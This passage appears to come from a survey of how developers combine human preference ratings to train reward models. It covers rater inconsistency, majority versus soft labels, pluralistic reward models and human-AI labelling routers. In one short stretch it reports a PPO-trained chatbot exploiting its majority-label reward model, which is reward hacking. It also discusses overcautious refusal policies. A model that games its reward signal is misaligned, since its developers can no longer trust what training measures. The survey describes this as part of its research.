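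Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that such instability is a reason to doubt whether some raters have a preference at all. In PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot conversations, one person scored the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. Of 683 near-identical pairs, each rated by one person, 20% had scores at least 15 points apart. A wider search in the paper's appendix found 55%, so the figure depends heavily on what counts as a repeat.

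The researchers also looked at PluriHarms, in which Americans rated how harmful prompts were. One person gave 100 to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to a rewording of it. For three pairs of prompts that the researchers judged equivalent, 17% of raters' scores differed by more than 30 points.

Their most striking claim is that removing inconsistent raters flips the majority verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts, but the paper's appendix does not clearly support this figure. The researchers repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and took a majority vote. Compared with drawing from all raters, the verdict changed for 17 prompts when they drew only from the more consistent half, and for 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. If PluriHarms has 150 prompts, as seems likely, 17 prompts is 11%, and 18.6% appears to come from adding the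 two counts. The researchers did not try a random half of the raters, which would have shown how many verdicts change by chance.

"Inconsistent" also has a different meaning in this test, which does not repeat questions. For each theme, such as self-harm or privacy, the researchers divided the variation in a person's scores by the variation in random sets of that person's scores. Someone who carefully separates mild from serious requests about self-harm will therefore look less consistent than someone who gives them all the same score.

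The less consistent half of raters rated prompts 13 points less harmful on average, so removing them makes the labels stricter, but not necessarily better. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still an open question whether filtering or weighting by consistency improves reward models.

They recommend a cheaper check that does use repeats. A project can show raters 5% to 8% of their items a second time, with at least 20 other items in between. If five people each rate 2,000 items at 50 cents per rating, repeating 5% adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. They suggest at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater. That is enough to catch someone who answers at random. It is not enough to rank the others, because with 20 repeats a measured consistency of 70% has a margin of error of about 20 points either way.

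Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that consistent raters are not necessarily accurate. A rater who always picks the longer response will pass every repeat test. They also found no separate group of bad raters in PluriHarms. Inconsistency varied gradually from person to person and depended more on the topic than on the rater, so a single reliability score per rater may miss much of it.

### When a minority view looks like error

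Dawid–Skene assumes that every item has one true label and that raters make errors independently. Suppose that, in the example with 100 comparisons, the two 60% raters always give the same answer because they share a taste or a misconception. Each then agrees with the third rater 58% of the time. The method will estimate that the pair are right 100% of the time and that the third rater, whose actual accuracy is 90%, is right only 58% of the time.

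On a question of taste, the third rater may want something different. Someone whose preferences are consistently the opposite of the majority's could fare even worse, because methods that reverse hostile raters' answers would count that person's votes as support for the responses they rejected.

Huang and colleagues reply that their "true preference" is a statistical summary and is not meant to impose one correct answer. But it affects training in much the same way as imposing one would. They note that creative writing and subjective advice tend to split raters and so receive low weights, which means the chatbot learns least from people's judgments on the questions where tastes differ most.

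One of the design decisions Coyne lists is whether to remove a rater who gives too many unexpected answers. The decision is hard because the same disagreement can be interpreted in different ways. *PluriHarms* (2026), which introduced a dataset of harm ratings, treats disagreement as real differences in perspective and reports that models that took account of individual raters predicted judgments better than models of the consensus. Ghafouri and colleagues used the same ratings as evidence of unreliable measurement. Both interpretations can be partly right, since a person may have a distinct view and still apply it inconsistently.

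Repeating some questions can help distinguish careless raters from those who hold a minority view. A rater who disagrees with others and also contradicts their own earlier answers is probably guessing or careless. If a dissenting rater gives the same answers again, they have a stable view, or at least a habit of answering that way.

Another approach is to look for groups before deciding who is reliable. Chhan and colleagues simulated 150 raters of a hopping robot, of whom 110 wanted it to move forward and 40 wanted it to jump high. The raters' weights fell into two clusters, and the team could identify the groups without knowing who belonged to which. When it combined each group's votes separately, about 1% of the minority's labels were wrong and none of the majority's were. After more training, the robot could do both and the clusters disappeared, because the same movements now satisfied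 both groups. A developer can therefore miss a difference in what raters want if the responses it shows them don't reveal it.

*NUTMEG* (2025) similarly extends the Dawid–Skene approach. It estimates each rater's competence but allows subgroups to have different true labels, so it can discount spam without treating a whole group's answers as mistakes. In tests on synthetic and real data, it recovered the groups' separate labels and improved models designed to learn from disagreement.

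Both methods require a record of which judgments came from the same person, which many public datasets lack. The developer must also decide whether to train on one group's labels, blend the groups' labels or preserve the minority view separately. Members of a group can also share a mistake rather than a value. For example, raters who skim and favour longer answers would form a cluster too, and the developer could not tell from their votes alone whether they were careless or wanted more detail.

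## Majority vote or recorded disagreement: an experiment on how labels are combined

A majority vote discards the minority's answers, whether those raters were careless or wanted something different. A developer can instead train on every rater's judgment, or on a soft label, which records how the raters split. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained the same models on the same ratings and varied how they combined the ratings. In separate experiments, they varied the rating scale, the group of raters and the training method.

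### Five ways to combine the same ratings

The team recruited 1,095 people through Prolific, a website that supplies research participants. About half lived in the United States and half in Germany. Each person read five chatbot responses and rated their agreement that each response was toxic, emotionally aware, sensitive, helpful and stereotypically biased, using a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". This produced 27,375 ratings, or 5,475 for each quality.

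All the prompts concerned gender, and many were hostile. The responses came from a chatbot without safety filtering. The researchers sometimes told it to answer as, for example, an empathetic person or a believer in patriarchy. On average, 3.1 people rated each of the 1,761 responses, and for 85% of the responses, the raters did not all choose the same point on the scale.

The team then used DPO to train seven open models with between 1 and 14 billion parameters. DPO needs pairs, so the researchers set responses with better toxicity ratings against responses with worse ones. They prepared the ratings in five ways. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored the trained models' answers for toxicity from 0 to 1. The table shows the average change from the same models before training:

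| How the team combined the ratings | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Kept every rating | −0.242 |
| Averaged them and rounded to the nearest point | −0.229 |
| Took the most common rating | −0.158 |
| Took one rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Kept only responses on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than taking the majority label. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries information and that treating it as noise weakens training.

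However, averaging worked about as well as keeping every rating, even though an average does not record disagreement. Ratings of 3, 3 and 3 give the same label as 1, 3 and 5. The experiment therefore shows that dissenting ratings contain useful information, but not that a model has to be given a record of how the raters split.

Majority voting was also at a disadvantage because about three raters using a five-point scale often produce no majority. Two raters who disagree always tie, and the team broke ties at random. If three raters each pick at random from three neighbouring points, all three will differ in two cases out of nine. Many "majority" labels must therefore have been one person's rating, which may be why they worked little better than using a single rater. Even when two of three raters agree, majority voting ignores how far away the third rating is. For ratings of 2, 2 and 5, it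 gives 2, whereas the average is 3. Neither problem arises when an odd number of raters choose between two responses and cannot call a tie.

The methods also differed in how much data they kept. Keeping every rating gave the models about three times as many ratings as keeping one per response. Requiring full agreement left only about 15% of the responses, so its poor result may mostly reflect losing the rest. NVIDIA removed just 10% of tasks for having widely spread scores, and its reward model improved. The amount of data is less likely to explain the gap between averaging and majority voting, because both leave one label per response.

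### Scales, groups and training methods

To test the rating scale, the team merged the two "agree" points and the two "disagree" points to make a three-point scale, then also dropped the neutral ratings to make a binary one. Training on the five-point, three-point and binary versions lowered toxicity by 0.242, 0.225 and 0.198 respectively, so the reduction was 22% larger with the five-point scale than with the binary one. Simplifying detailed ratings after collecting them therefore made training less effective at reducing toxicity. Because participants only used the five-point scale, the experiment doesn't show how they would have answered a yes-or-no question, which they might find quicker or interpret differently.

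Ratings also differed between groups of raters. After adjusting for country, age, politics and ethnicity, men's odds of giving a higher toxicity rating were 18% lower than women's. Conservatives' odds of giving a higher rating for emotional awareness were 27% higher than liberals', and Black participants' odds were 44% higher than white participants'. These are differences in odds, so the ratings themselves differed by less than the percentages may suggest.

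The team trained models on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups:

| Ratings used for training | Quality scored | Difference between the trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Women's instead of men's | Toxicity | −0.035 |
| Liberals' instead of conservatives' | Emotional awareness | +0.049 |
| White instead of Black participants' | Emotional awareness | +0.046 |

For toxicity, how the team combined the ratings mattered more than whose ratings the models learned from. Switching from majority labels to all ratings made a difference of 0.084, more than twice the difference between women's and men's ratings. Raters within each group also disagreed about toxicity, with agreement between 0.33 and 0.44 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa.

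The last experiment compared DPO with GRPO, an algorithm that generates several responses to a prompt and rewards those that score above the group's average. The models were trained on toxicity and emotional awareness together. DPO lowered toxicity by 0.159 and raised emotional awareness by 0.084, while GRPO's improvements were only 0.020 and 0.029. The difference may be due more to the set-up than to the algorithms, because GRPO learns from newly generated responses and the participants had rated only old ones.

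DPO training on ratings of emotional awareness alone lowered toxicity by about 0.146, almost as much as training on majority labels for toxicity itself. Much of the reduction therefore seems to come from something the two sets of ratings share, perhaps a preference for polite responses.

### One judge for all the models

Two experts checked 50 responses, and GPT-4o-mini's scores matched theirs 85% of the time. That supports using GPT-4o-mini as a rough measure of toxicity, but it is a poor measure of whether a model serves people who disagree, because it applies a single standard to every response. Black participants saw more emotional awareness in the original responses than white participants did. A model trained on Black participants' ratings might seem more emotionally aware to them even though GPT-4o-mini scores it lower. To find out, the researchers would have had to ask the participants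 to rate the trained models.

The experiments also did not measure whether the trained models were still helpful, and a model can avoid toxicity by saying very little. The researchers did check general knowledge with 1,000 questions from a test called MMLU. Averaged over the seven models, accuracy rose by 0.1 percentage points after training on all ratings and fell by 1.0 after training on majority labels, but some individual models improved and others got worse. All seven were "uncensored" models that produced a lot of toxic output before this training, so the choice of label might matter less for a model that already has safety training.

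### Why raters disagree

Whether a developer should keep disagreement depends on where it comes from. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied this for ordinary chatbot requests, and Xu and colleagues cite it for their point that only a small share of disagreement is pure error. Zhang, Wang and colleagues obtained the individual judgments behind MultiPref and HelpSteer2, including those on tasks that NVIDIA had filtered out. They then selected the pairs on which raters preferred different responses, excluding those where no rater had more than a slight preference. These contested pairs made up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2.

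The researchers read samples of them and sorted the causes into ten categories. A pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%:

| Cause of the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt has several reasonable readings | 20% | 22% |
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Taste, especially in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
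| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| What the model says it is able to do | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Two of the examples have no right answer for a majority vote to find. In one, a user asks whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and the two responses are 356 and 53 words long. In the other, a user tells the chatbot to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. In one response the chatbot describes itself as a server, and in the other it displays a command prompt and waits for input.

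The classification involves judgment too. Three of the researchers sorted the same 50 pairs from each dataset and agreed with a kappa of just under 0.6. Zhang and colleagues also note that errors can be hard for raters to spot, so some disagreements that look like differences in taste may come from a mistake that only one rater noticed.

Wider recruitment probably brings in more of these differences. PRISM, the dataset in which people scored chatbot replies out of 100, has 1,500 participants from 75 countries. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites it as evidence that preferences are subjective and depend on context.

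Many of these studies measure results with AI judges, whose verdicts tend not to reflect such disputes. Zhang and colleagues gave one judge the pairs from MultiPref and allowed it to declare ties. It named a winner in 74% of contested pairs and 73% of pairs on which raters agreed. When raters disagreed about whether the chatbot should have complied with a risky request, the judge preferred the response that complied in 68% of cases and the refusal in 18%. A developer who keeps disagreement in the training data and then evaluates the chatbot with such a judge may therefore see no improvement, or even a decline.

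### What a soft label teaches a reward model

Suppose three of five raters prefer response A and two prefer B. A majority label sets the training target to 1, as if everyone had chosen A. A soft label sets it to 0.6. If P is the reward model's predicted probability that a rater prefers A, the losses are

- majority label: −log P
- soft label: −0.6 × log P − 0.4 × log(1 − P)

Training on the five votes as separate examples gives exactly five times the soft-label loss, so it teaches the same lesson. The table shows how both losses change as the model widens the gap between the two scores:

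| Score of A minus score of B | P | Loss, majority label | Loss, soft label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.41 | 60% | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 0.93 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.02 | 1.62 |

With the soft label, the loss is lowest when the gap between the scores is 0.41, where the model predicts 60%, and it rises if the gap widens further. With the majority label, the loss keeps falling however wide the gap becomes, and a 3–2 vote has exactly the same effect on training as a 5–0 vote.

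Majority labels will not usually push the gap to infinity, because a reward model averages over similar comparisons. If 60% of people prefer a certain kind of response, a majority of five raters will favour it 68% of the time, and the gap will settle near 0.77. With 25 raters per comparison, the majority will favour it 85% of the time and the gap will be 1.70. Adding raters to each comparison therefore makes majority labels overstate the preference more. Soft labels and single ratings both give a gap of 0.41, regardless of the number of raters.

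A chatbot trained with soft labels may still give the less popular answer far less than 40% of the time. With the usual penalty, weighted by β, the best possible model multiplies each response's starting probability by e^(score/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose A and B start out equally likely and β is 0.1. The trained chatbot will pick A over B 98.3% of the time if A's score is 0.41 higher, and 99.95% of the time if it is 0.77 higher. Soft labels make the reward model's predictions reflect the raters' disagreement more accurately, but strong optimisation can still nearly eliminate the minority's answer.

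### Soft labels and majority labels compared

Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B reward models either on majority labels or on every rater's separate judgment. They then tested how well the models predicted individual raters' choices on 500 new pairs each from MultiPref and HelpSteer2. On MultiPref, the majority-label model was right 66.3% of the time and the model trained on separate judgments 64.8%. On HelpSteer2, the figures were 68.3% and 67.8%. These differences are small enough to be due to chance, but they provide no evidence that keeping every judgment improves accuracy.

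Training on every vote did make the reward model less confident, as the arithmetic predicts, but it didn't teach the model which pairs divide people. On MultiPref pairs where no rater opposed the majority's choice, the model's average predicted probability for the response it favoured was 67%, compared with 79% for the majority-label model, even though high confidence was justified on these pairs. The researchers then tested whether the model could identify contested pairs, using a narrow score gap as the sign of one. They measured how often it gave a contested pair a narrower gap than an agreed one, where guessing would score 50%. It did so 44% of the time on MultiPref and 49% on HelpSteer2, compared with 46% and 48% for the majority-label model.

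Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, include a more direct comparison. They trained Llama models with soft labels and with majority labels on four datasets, and tested them on RewardBench. The Brier score in the table is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the correct answer, so lower is better, and a model that always predicts 50% scores 0.25. These are the results for their smallest and largest models:

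| Parameters | Training data | Accuracy, soft | Accuracy, majority | Brier, soft | Brier, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | MultiPref | 44.7% | 58.6% | 0.264 | 0.310 |
| 1 billion | HelpSteer2 | 72.2% | 73.5% | 0.204 | 0.198 |
| 1 billion | HelpSteer3 | 69.1% | 64.8% | 0.222 | 0.252 |
| 1 billion | PersonalLLM | 71.3% | 68.6% | 0.239 | 0.270 |
| 8 billion | MultiPref | 72.6% | 69.0% | 0.203 | 0.244 |
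| 8 billion | HelpSteer2 | 87.1% | 85.1% | 0.130 | 0.141 |

Soft labels gave better probabilities in five of the six cases. The accuracy results were mixed. On MultiPref, majority labels gave 14 points higher accuracy than soft labels with the small model, but almost 4 points lower with the large one. On a second test, PPE-P, the same models' accuracy differed by at most one point between the two label types.

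Both versions omitted pairs with evenly split votes, so the soft-label models were never trained on the most contested cases. RewardBench does not test such cases either. PersonalLLM contains no human disagreement, because its ten "raters" are reward models.

The two kinds of label differed more when the team used reward models trained on MultiPref to train a chatbot. With PPO, the chatbot whose reward model was trained on majority labels soon began to exploit it, and its answers got worse according to a larger, independent reward model. Fang and colleagues do not report the same rapid decline for soft labels. When they used the reward models only to pick the best of several responses, the two kinds of label performed similarly. This would be expected if soft labels mostly change the size of the gaps between scores rather than the order of the responses, since the size of the gaps affects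 PPO but not which response is picked as best. However, this was a single experiment with a small chatbot, and no person judged the results.

### Telling a close call from a divided public

A 3–2 vote can mean that all five raters find the responses about equally good and pick one almost at random, or that three raters love a response that the other two hate. A reward model that gives each response a single score can only represent both cases as a small gap between the two scores.

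Zhang and colleagues therefore trained models that predict an average score and a spread for each response, where a large spread means opinions vary widely. These models were as accurate as the ordinary ones and better at recognising contested pairs. They ranked a contested pair as more divisive than an agreed one 62% of the time on MultiPref and 58% on HelpSteer2. A model that predicted how many raters would give a response each score from 1 to 5 reached 65% on HelpSteer2, which is better than guessing but still far from reliable.

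Such models have a mathematical weakness that Fang and colleagues set out to fix. Write r for a response's average score and s for its spread. The predicted probability that a rater prefers A to B is

P = Φ((r(A) − r(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. Doubling every score and every spread leaves P unchanged, so comparisons alone cannot settle how large either should be.

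Their solution adds two labels for each response, which record whether it clears a low bar and a high bar for quality. Two bars are enough to work out the two unknowns, the response's average and its spread. Suppose the bars are at −1 and 1. If a response has an 84% chance of clearing the low bar and a 16% chance of clearing the high one, its average must be 0 and its spread 1. If the chances are 69% and 31%, the average is still 0 but the spread is 2.

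The new models did considerably better. The 8-billion-parameter model trained on MultiPref scored up to 83.1% on RewardBench, compared with 72.6% for ordinary soft labels. But the extra labels came from AI systems, not from the raters. One of these systems, a reward model called Skywork, scores 93.1% on RewardBench by itself, so the new models may have picked up some of these systems' ability to recognise good responses. A fairer comparison would have given the ordinary soft-label model the same extra information. Models that predicted a spread without the extra labels did about as well as ordinary ones.

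A developer also has to decide how to use the predicted spread. Fang and colleagues found that they could choose better responses by subtracting a multiple of the spread from the average score, which penalises responses that raters disagree about. This may suit a general chatbot, but it disadvantages people whose favourite responses are divisive.

### Several reward models instead of one

In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) propose training a small group of reward models that disagree in the same proportions as people do, a property they call pairwise calibration. If 60% of raters prefer A to B, models with 60% of the total weight should score A higher.

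Suppose the vote is 3–2 for A over B on one prompt and 4–1 for C over D on another. Three reward models with weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 can match both votes if the first scores A and C higher, the second B and C, and the third B and D. A single reward model that always sides with the majority would be off by 0.4 on the first vote and 0.2 on the second.

The method does not require a record of which rater cast which vote. Without that record, however, the reward models may not correspond to any real groups, because many different populations could produce the same votes. Halpern and colleagues prove that a small set of models can come close to matching the votes. The number of models needed grows at most in proportion to 1/ε, where ε is the average squared error the developer will accept. They also prove that finding a perfect set is computationally intractable in general (unless P = NP),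 even for one prompt. They therefore add one model at a time, train it on the errors the existing models leave, and recalculate the weights.

On four datasets, two to four models together matched the votes on new prompts better than any single model that picks a side could. This is a weak test, however, because the team did not compare its method with a soft-label model, which can predict 60% for a 3–2 vote instead of picking a side.

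The stronger argument for several reward models is that a developer can use each one to train a separate chatbot. The developer can then show users several answers, let them choose the chatbot they like, or pick one at random according to the weights. Random selection could ensure that the minority's answers still appear sometimes, which a single soft-label reward model cannot. Halpern and colleagues did not train these chatbots, but they used the reward models to rank 100 responses to each of 50 prompts and found that the rankings differed. They also prove that a developer can drop the most extreme models and still match the votes fairly well. They say that on sensitive topics a neutral answer may be better than mirroring the population.

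### When more than one response is acceptable

Raters who must pick the better of two responses cannot report that both are acceptable. Chua and colleagues therefore asked 20 Malaysians to mark each of three AI-written responses to a prompt as acceptable or not, and to explain why. The 107 prompts came from topics in Malaysian online discussions, such as whether a private company should use Malay. Three people judged the responses to each prompt.

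Participants accepted more than one response in 70% of cases. At least two responses had majority support on 85 of the 107 prompts (79%). Chua and colleagues argue that training on a single winner would discard legitimate answers. Their example is the date of Malaysia's independence, which could be 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when it joined with other territories to form Malaysia.

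The 79% figure reflects how readily participants accepted responses, and cannot show that they agreed on which ones deserved acceptance. They accepted 65% of all responses. If they had accepted that share at random, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more responses with majority support. The written explanations are better evidence. For the question about Malay, all three participants accepted practical advice on working in a company, and two also accepted a response about the tension between national identity and business practice.

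A person can accept two responses and still prefer one, so these judgments do not show that comparisons are wrong. A reward model still gives the losing response a score, and soft labels can keep that score close to the winner's. But asking whether each response is acceptable would help a developer distinguish a choice between two good answers from a choice between a good one and a bad one. It would also let people supply the kind of quality label that Fang and colleagues took from AI systems. Chua and colleagues did not train a model, so the value of this extra question for training is unknown.

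### Where majority labels still make sense

If a question has a right answer, a soft label can represent raters' errors as differences of taste. Suppose five raters judge which of two proofs is correct, each is right 84% of the time and they err independently. After a 3–2 vote, the probability that the majority is right is 84%. After a 4–1 vote, it is over 99%. The soft labels would be 0.6 and 0.8, so they would train the reward model to be much less certain than the evidence warrants. The majority target of 1 is too high for the 3–2 vote but almost exactly right for the 4–1 vote. The Dawid–Skene method calculates these probabilities directly, so it is a better choice than either label when the developer has enough data on each rater.

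With few raters, soft labels are also noisy. If 60% of people prefer A, the share in a random group of five will typically miss that figure by about 20 percentage points. Even if 84% prefer A, five raters will split 3–2 in its favour 15% of the time. Averaging in the reward model removes much of this noise, but a single 3–2 vote is not a reliable measure of public opinion.

Majority labels are also simpler to use. Standard DPO needs one chosen and one rejected response, which a majority label provides. Taking the majority on each pair before fitting also ensures some voting properties that fitting to all the votes can violate.

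For some questions, neither rule is right. If one rater in five notices that a response contains dangerous instructions, a majority label discards the warning and a soft label gives it a fifth of the weight. Zhang and colleagues mention a stricter policy, under which the chatbot refuses if any user thinks it should. This protects against a danger that most raters overlook, but it lets one overcautious person block a useful answer.

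A developer can postpone the choice by storing the individual votes, since it can use them to calculate a majority label, an average or a soft label later but cannot recover them from a majority label. The public versions of MultiPref and HelpSteer2 originally contained only combined labels, so Zhang and colleagues could study the disagreements only because the datasets' creators still had the individual judgments.

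## MultiPref: deciding which comparisons people should judge

Soft labels and majority labels both require a developer to pay several people to judge the same comparison. MultiPref, the dataset behind many of the soft-label results, was built to study which comparisons people need to judge in the first place. An AI model can judge a comparison far more cheaply than a person and will often choose the same response. In *Hybrid Preferences*, Miranda, Wang and colleagues (2025) therefore developed a router, a program that decides whether a person or an AI model should judge each comparison.

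Four people judged each MultiPref comparison, two of them ordinary crowdworkers and two with expertise in the subject. They said which response was better overall and by how much, with ties allowed, and also compared the responses on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. Zhang and colleagues report that the raters were recruited through Prolific. GPT-4 judged the same comparisons, so each has both a human and an AI label.

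The raters often disagreed. Their weighted kappa was 0.268, compared with 0.389 for HelpSteer2's unfiltered scores, and on 11% of comparisons raters strongly preferred opposite responses. Human labels are therefore not always reliable enough to check AI labels against. Miranda and colleagues instead judged labels by how well a reward model trained on them performed.

### Predicting the value of a human judgment

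Their method works as follows:

1. Describe each comparison by its features, such as the prompt's subject, its complexity, how much of a safety concern it raises and how similar the two responses are.
2. Create many versions of the dataset, each with human labels on a different selection of comparisons and AI labels on the rest.
3. Train a reward model on each version and test it on RewardBench.
4. Fit a formula that predicts the test score from the number of human-labelled comparisons with each feature.
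5. Use the formula to find the mix of labels with the highest predicted score.

In its simplest form, the formula is

predicted score = b + w₁n₁ + w₂n₂ + …

where n₁ is the number of human-labelled comparisons with the first feature, w₁ is the value of each one, and b is the predicted score with AI labels only. Suppose that a human label adds 0.002 points if the prompt raises a moderate safety concern and 0.001 if it is moderately complex, but subtracts 0.001 if it is a simple factual question. A human label on a comparison with the first two features is then worth 0.003 points, while the factual question is better left to the AI. If people can judge 1,000 comparisons, the router sends them the 1,000 with the highest values. A quadratic version of the formula allows the value of each additional label to fall as people judge more comparisons of the same kind.

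The best mixes produced reward models that scored 7% to 13% higher on RewardBench than those trained only on human labels or only on AI labels. Routed mixes generally did better than random mixes with the same number of human labels. When the team used the reward models to pick the best of several responses on other benchmarks, the advantage was 2% to 3%. Prompts with moderate safety concerns or moderate complexity benefited most from human judgment. Perhaps GPT-4 handled the simple and harmless prompts well, while people also found the most complex ones hard to judge.

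The router learns from RewardBench scores, so it favours human labels that help on that test. A developer who cares about humour or tone would need a different test, and might get a different router. The weights also depend on the AI judge, GPT-4, which is long out of date. With a better judge, human labels would be useful for fewer comparisons.

Training the router is expensive too, because people and the AI must both label the first dataset. The developer saves money only when applying the router to new comparisons. The most relevant result for a developer is therefore that the method also worked on three other datasets, although the researchers simulated the routing there with existing human labels.

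A simpler approach is to have an AI critic look for mistakes in the AI labels and ask people to check the ones it flags. If 85% of the AI labels are right and the critic is perfect, people have to check only 15%. Real critics miss some errors, but *ACT as Human* (2025) found that a 10% buffer on top of this ideal budget nearly eliminated the resulting loss in the trained model's accuracy on four of six datasets, and reduced it on the other two.

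AI judgments can also help a developer choose which human judgments to buy when evaluating finished models. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) tested this on 3,355 human judgments of responses from six chatbots and found that using an AI judge's scores to choose which judgments to buy saved money. But *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) found that, for any fixed number of human judgments, the relative benefit of its selection method shrank as the developer bought more AI judgments.

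### Choosing pairs on which the reward model is unsure

Active learning, an older approach, uses what a model has learned so far to choose the next items for people to label. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) applied it to chatbot responses. For each prompt, a small Google model generated 100 responses, and an ensemble of ten small reward models scored them. The paper used disagreement among the ten as a measure of uncertainty.

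A method called infomax picks the pair of responses on which the reward models' predicted probabilities vary most. Suppose all ten models give response A a 50% chance of beating B. Their predictions are the same, so another judgment would add little information. For C and D, five models give C a 90% chance and five give it 10%. The average is again 50%, but infomax would choose this pair because at least five models must be badly wrong, and a human judgment would help show which.

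Double Thompson sampling focuses comparisons on responses that might be the best. It picks one of the ten reward models at random and takes the response it scores highest, then repeats the draw until it gets a different response. Raters compare the two.

With about a tenth as many judgments, double Thompson sampling matched the performance that random sampling reached with 30,000 pairs. Infomax did well at first but later fell far behind, possibly because it kept collecting information about responses already known to be poor. A larger reward model replaced human raters, choosing between responses randomly, with probabilities based on its scores. The same model also judged the results.

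A follow-up, *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), used fewer than 20,000 simulated judgments to match the results of ordinary training with 200,000. Out of 16 responses, the method picked the two whose comparison had the most uncertain outcome. For one prompt, which asked whether a comment was positive or negative, the least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral."

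The tenfold saving reflects both the selection of pairs and updates to the chatbot during collection. The ordinary method collected every judgment on responses from the original chatbot, while the new method updated the chatbot after each batch of 64. When Asghari and colleagues kept these updates but chose pairs at random, the method still did much better than the ordinary one. They project a 1,000-fold saving at a million judgments, but this extrapolates far beyond their data.

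### Tests in which random choice did as well

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) trained four small models, of up to 7 billion parameters, on responses they generated during training. It compared choosing response pairs at random with a two-step rule that first selected the prompts for which the model's output was most uncertain, then the pairs with the largest gap in the model's implied scores. The rule did not consistently improve win rate, and it made each cycle of choosing pairs and training about 20 times slower. The researchers suggest that a modern model's own responses are varied enough for a random sample to be informative.

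Selecting pairs did protect the weakest model, Gemma 2B. Its average score on general benchmarks hardly changed with selected pairs. With random pairs, some runs went badly wrong, and the average fell by 10 or 12 points, depending on the judge.

Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, compared more rules. For each prompt, they chose two responses from a pool written by 30 models and had an AI judge pick the better one. They then trained a chatbot and a separate reward model on the results. The table shows the gains in points over the starting model:

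| How the team chose each pair | Average of four chatbot tests | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Most uncertain outcome (infomax) | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| Largest plausible gap in quality | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| A large model's response against a small one's, with no judge | 13.7 | 10.0 |

The researchers treat differences of at least 0.8 points on the chatbot tests and 2 points on RewardBench 2 as significant. By this standard, double Thompson sampling, the best method in the 2024 experiment, did significantly worse than random choice on both. It tends to pick two strong responses, which helps find the best one, but a chatbot seems to learn more from a good response paired with a clearly worse one. In the 2024 experiment, the reward model had to find the best of 100 responses from a single model, which required comparisons between strong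 candidates.

Choosing pairs with large quality gaps also reduced the amount of data needed. Chatbots trained on 5,000 to 10,000 such pairs outperformed those trained on 60,000 random pairs. Reward models needed about 40,000 such pairs to match those trained on the complete original dataset. Much of the chatbots' gain came from AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which an AI judge compares responses.

A pair can make good training data without needing a person to judge it, because an AI judge will usually pick the better response when the difference is clear. The method in the last row of the table used no judge and treated the larger model's response as the better one. This worked for the chatbot but not for the reward model, which needed more varied examples. Neither 2026 study involved human raters, who may handle close comparisons differently from AI judges.

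### Human checks on a dataset of 40 million pairs

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) at Skywork AI used human judgments to guide AI labelling on a much larger scale. They started with preference pairs from public datasets, many of them with unreliable labels. They trained a reward model on AI labels, tested it on pairs that people had checked, and then looked for unchecked pairs similar to those the model did poorly on.

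If the reward model gives the response that people chose a probability p of winning, the number of similar pairs to retrieve is

- 8, if p is 0.5 or less
- 8 × (1 − p), rounded up, if p is above 0.5

A wrong prediction therefore leads to eight new pairs, a correct one made with 60% confidence to four, and a correct one made with 90% confidence to one. AI models judged these pairs after reading similar examples that people had labelled. The team repeated the process eight times and collected about a million pairs. It then used reward models and AI judges to check tens of millions more without further human work. Overall, it kept 26 million of 40 million pairs.

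The best reward model trained on these 26 million pairs had 8 billion parameters and averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks. The best earlier open model, with 70 billion parameters, averaged 73.8. In tests on an early version of the dataset, adding 12 million unchecked pairs did not improve on the team's first model, so the amount of data alone can't explain the result.

In a smaller experiment on the first round, selecting pairs with AI judges alone raised the average score by 0.1 points, while human checking raised it by 2.3. Giving the AI judges similar human-labelled examples improved on AI judging alone by 0.9 points. The team did not compare its search for difficult pairs with a random sample of the same size, so the search's contribution is unknown.

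How people judged the pairs mattered a great deal. Starting from a reward model that scored 71.0, the team gave the same raters different kinds of help:

| What the raters had | Reward model's score |
|---|---|
| The conversation and the two responses | 71.4 |
| Also AI-written notes on the task and what a good response needs | 72.1 |
| Also a detailed procedure, search engines and AI assistants | 74.2 |

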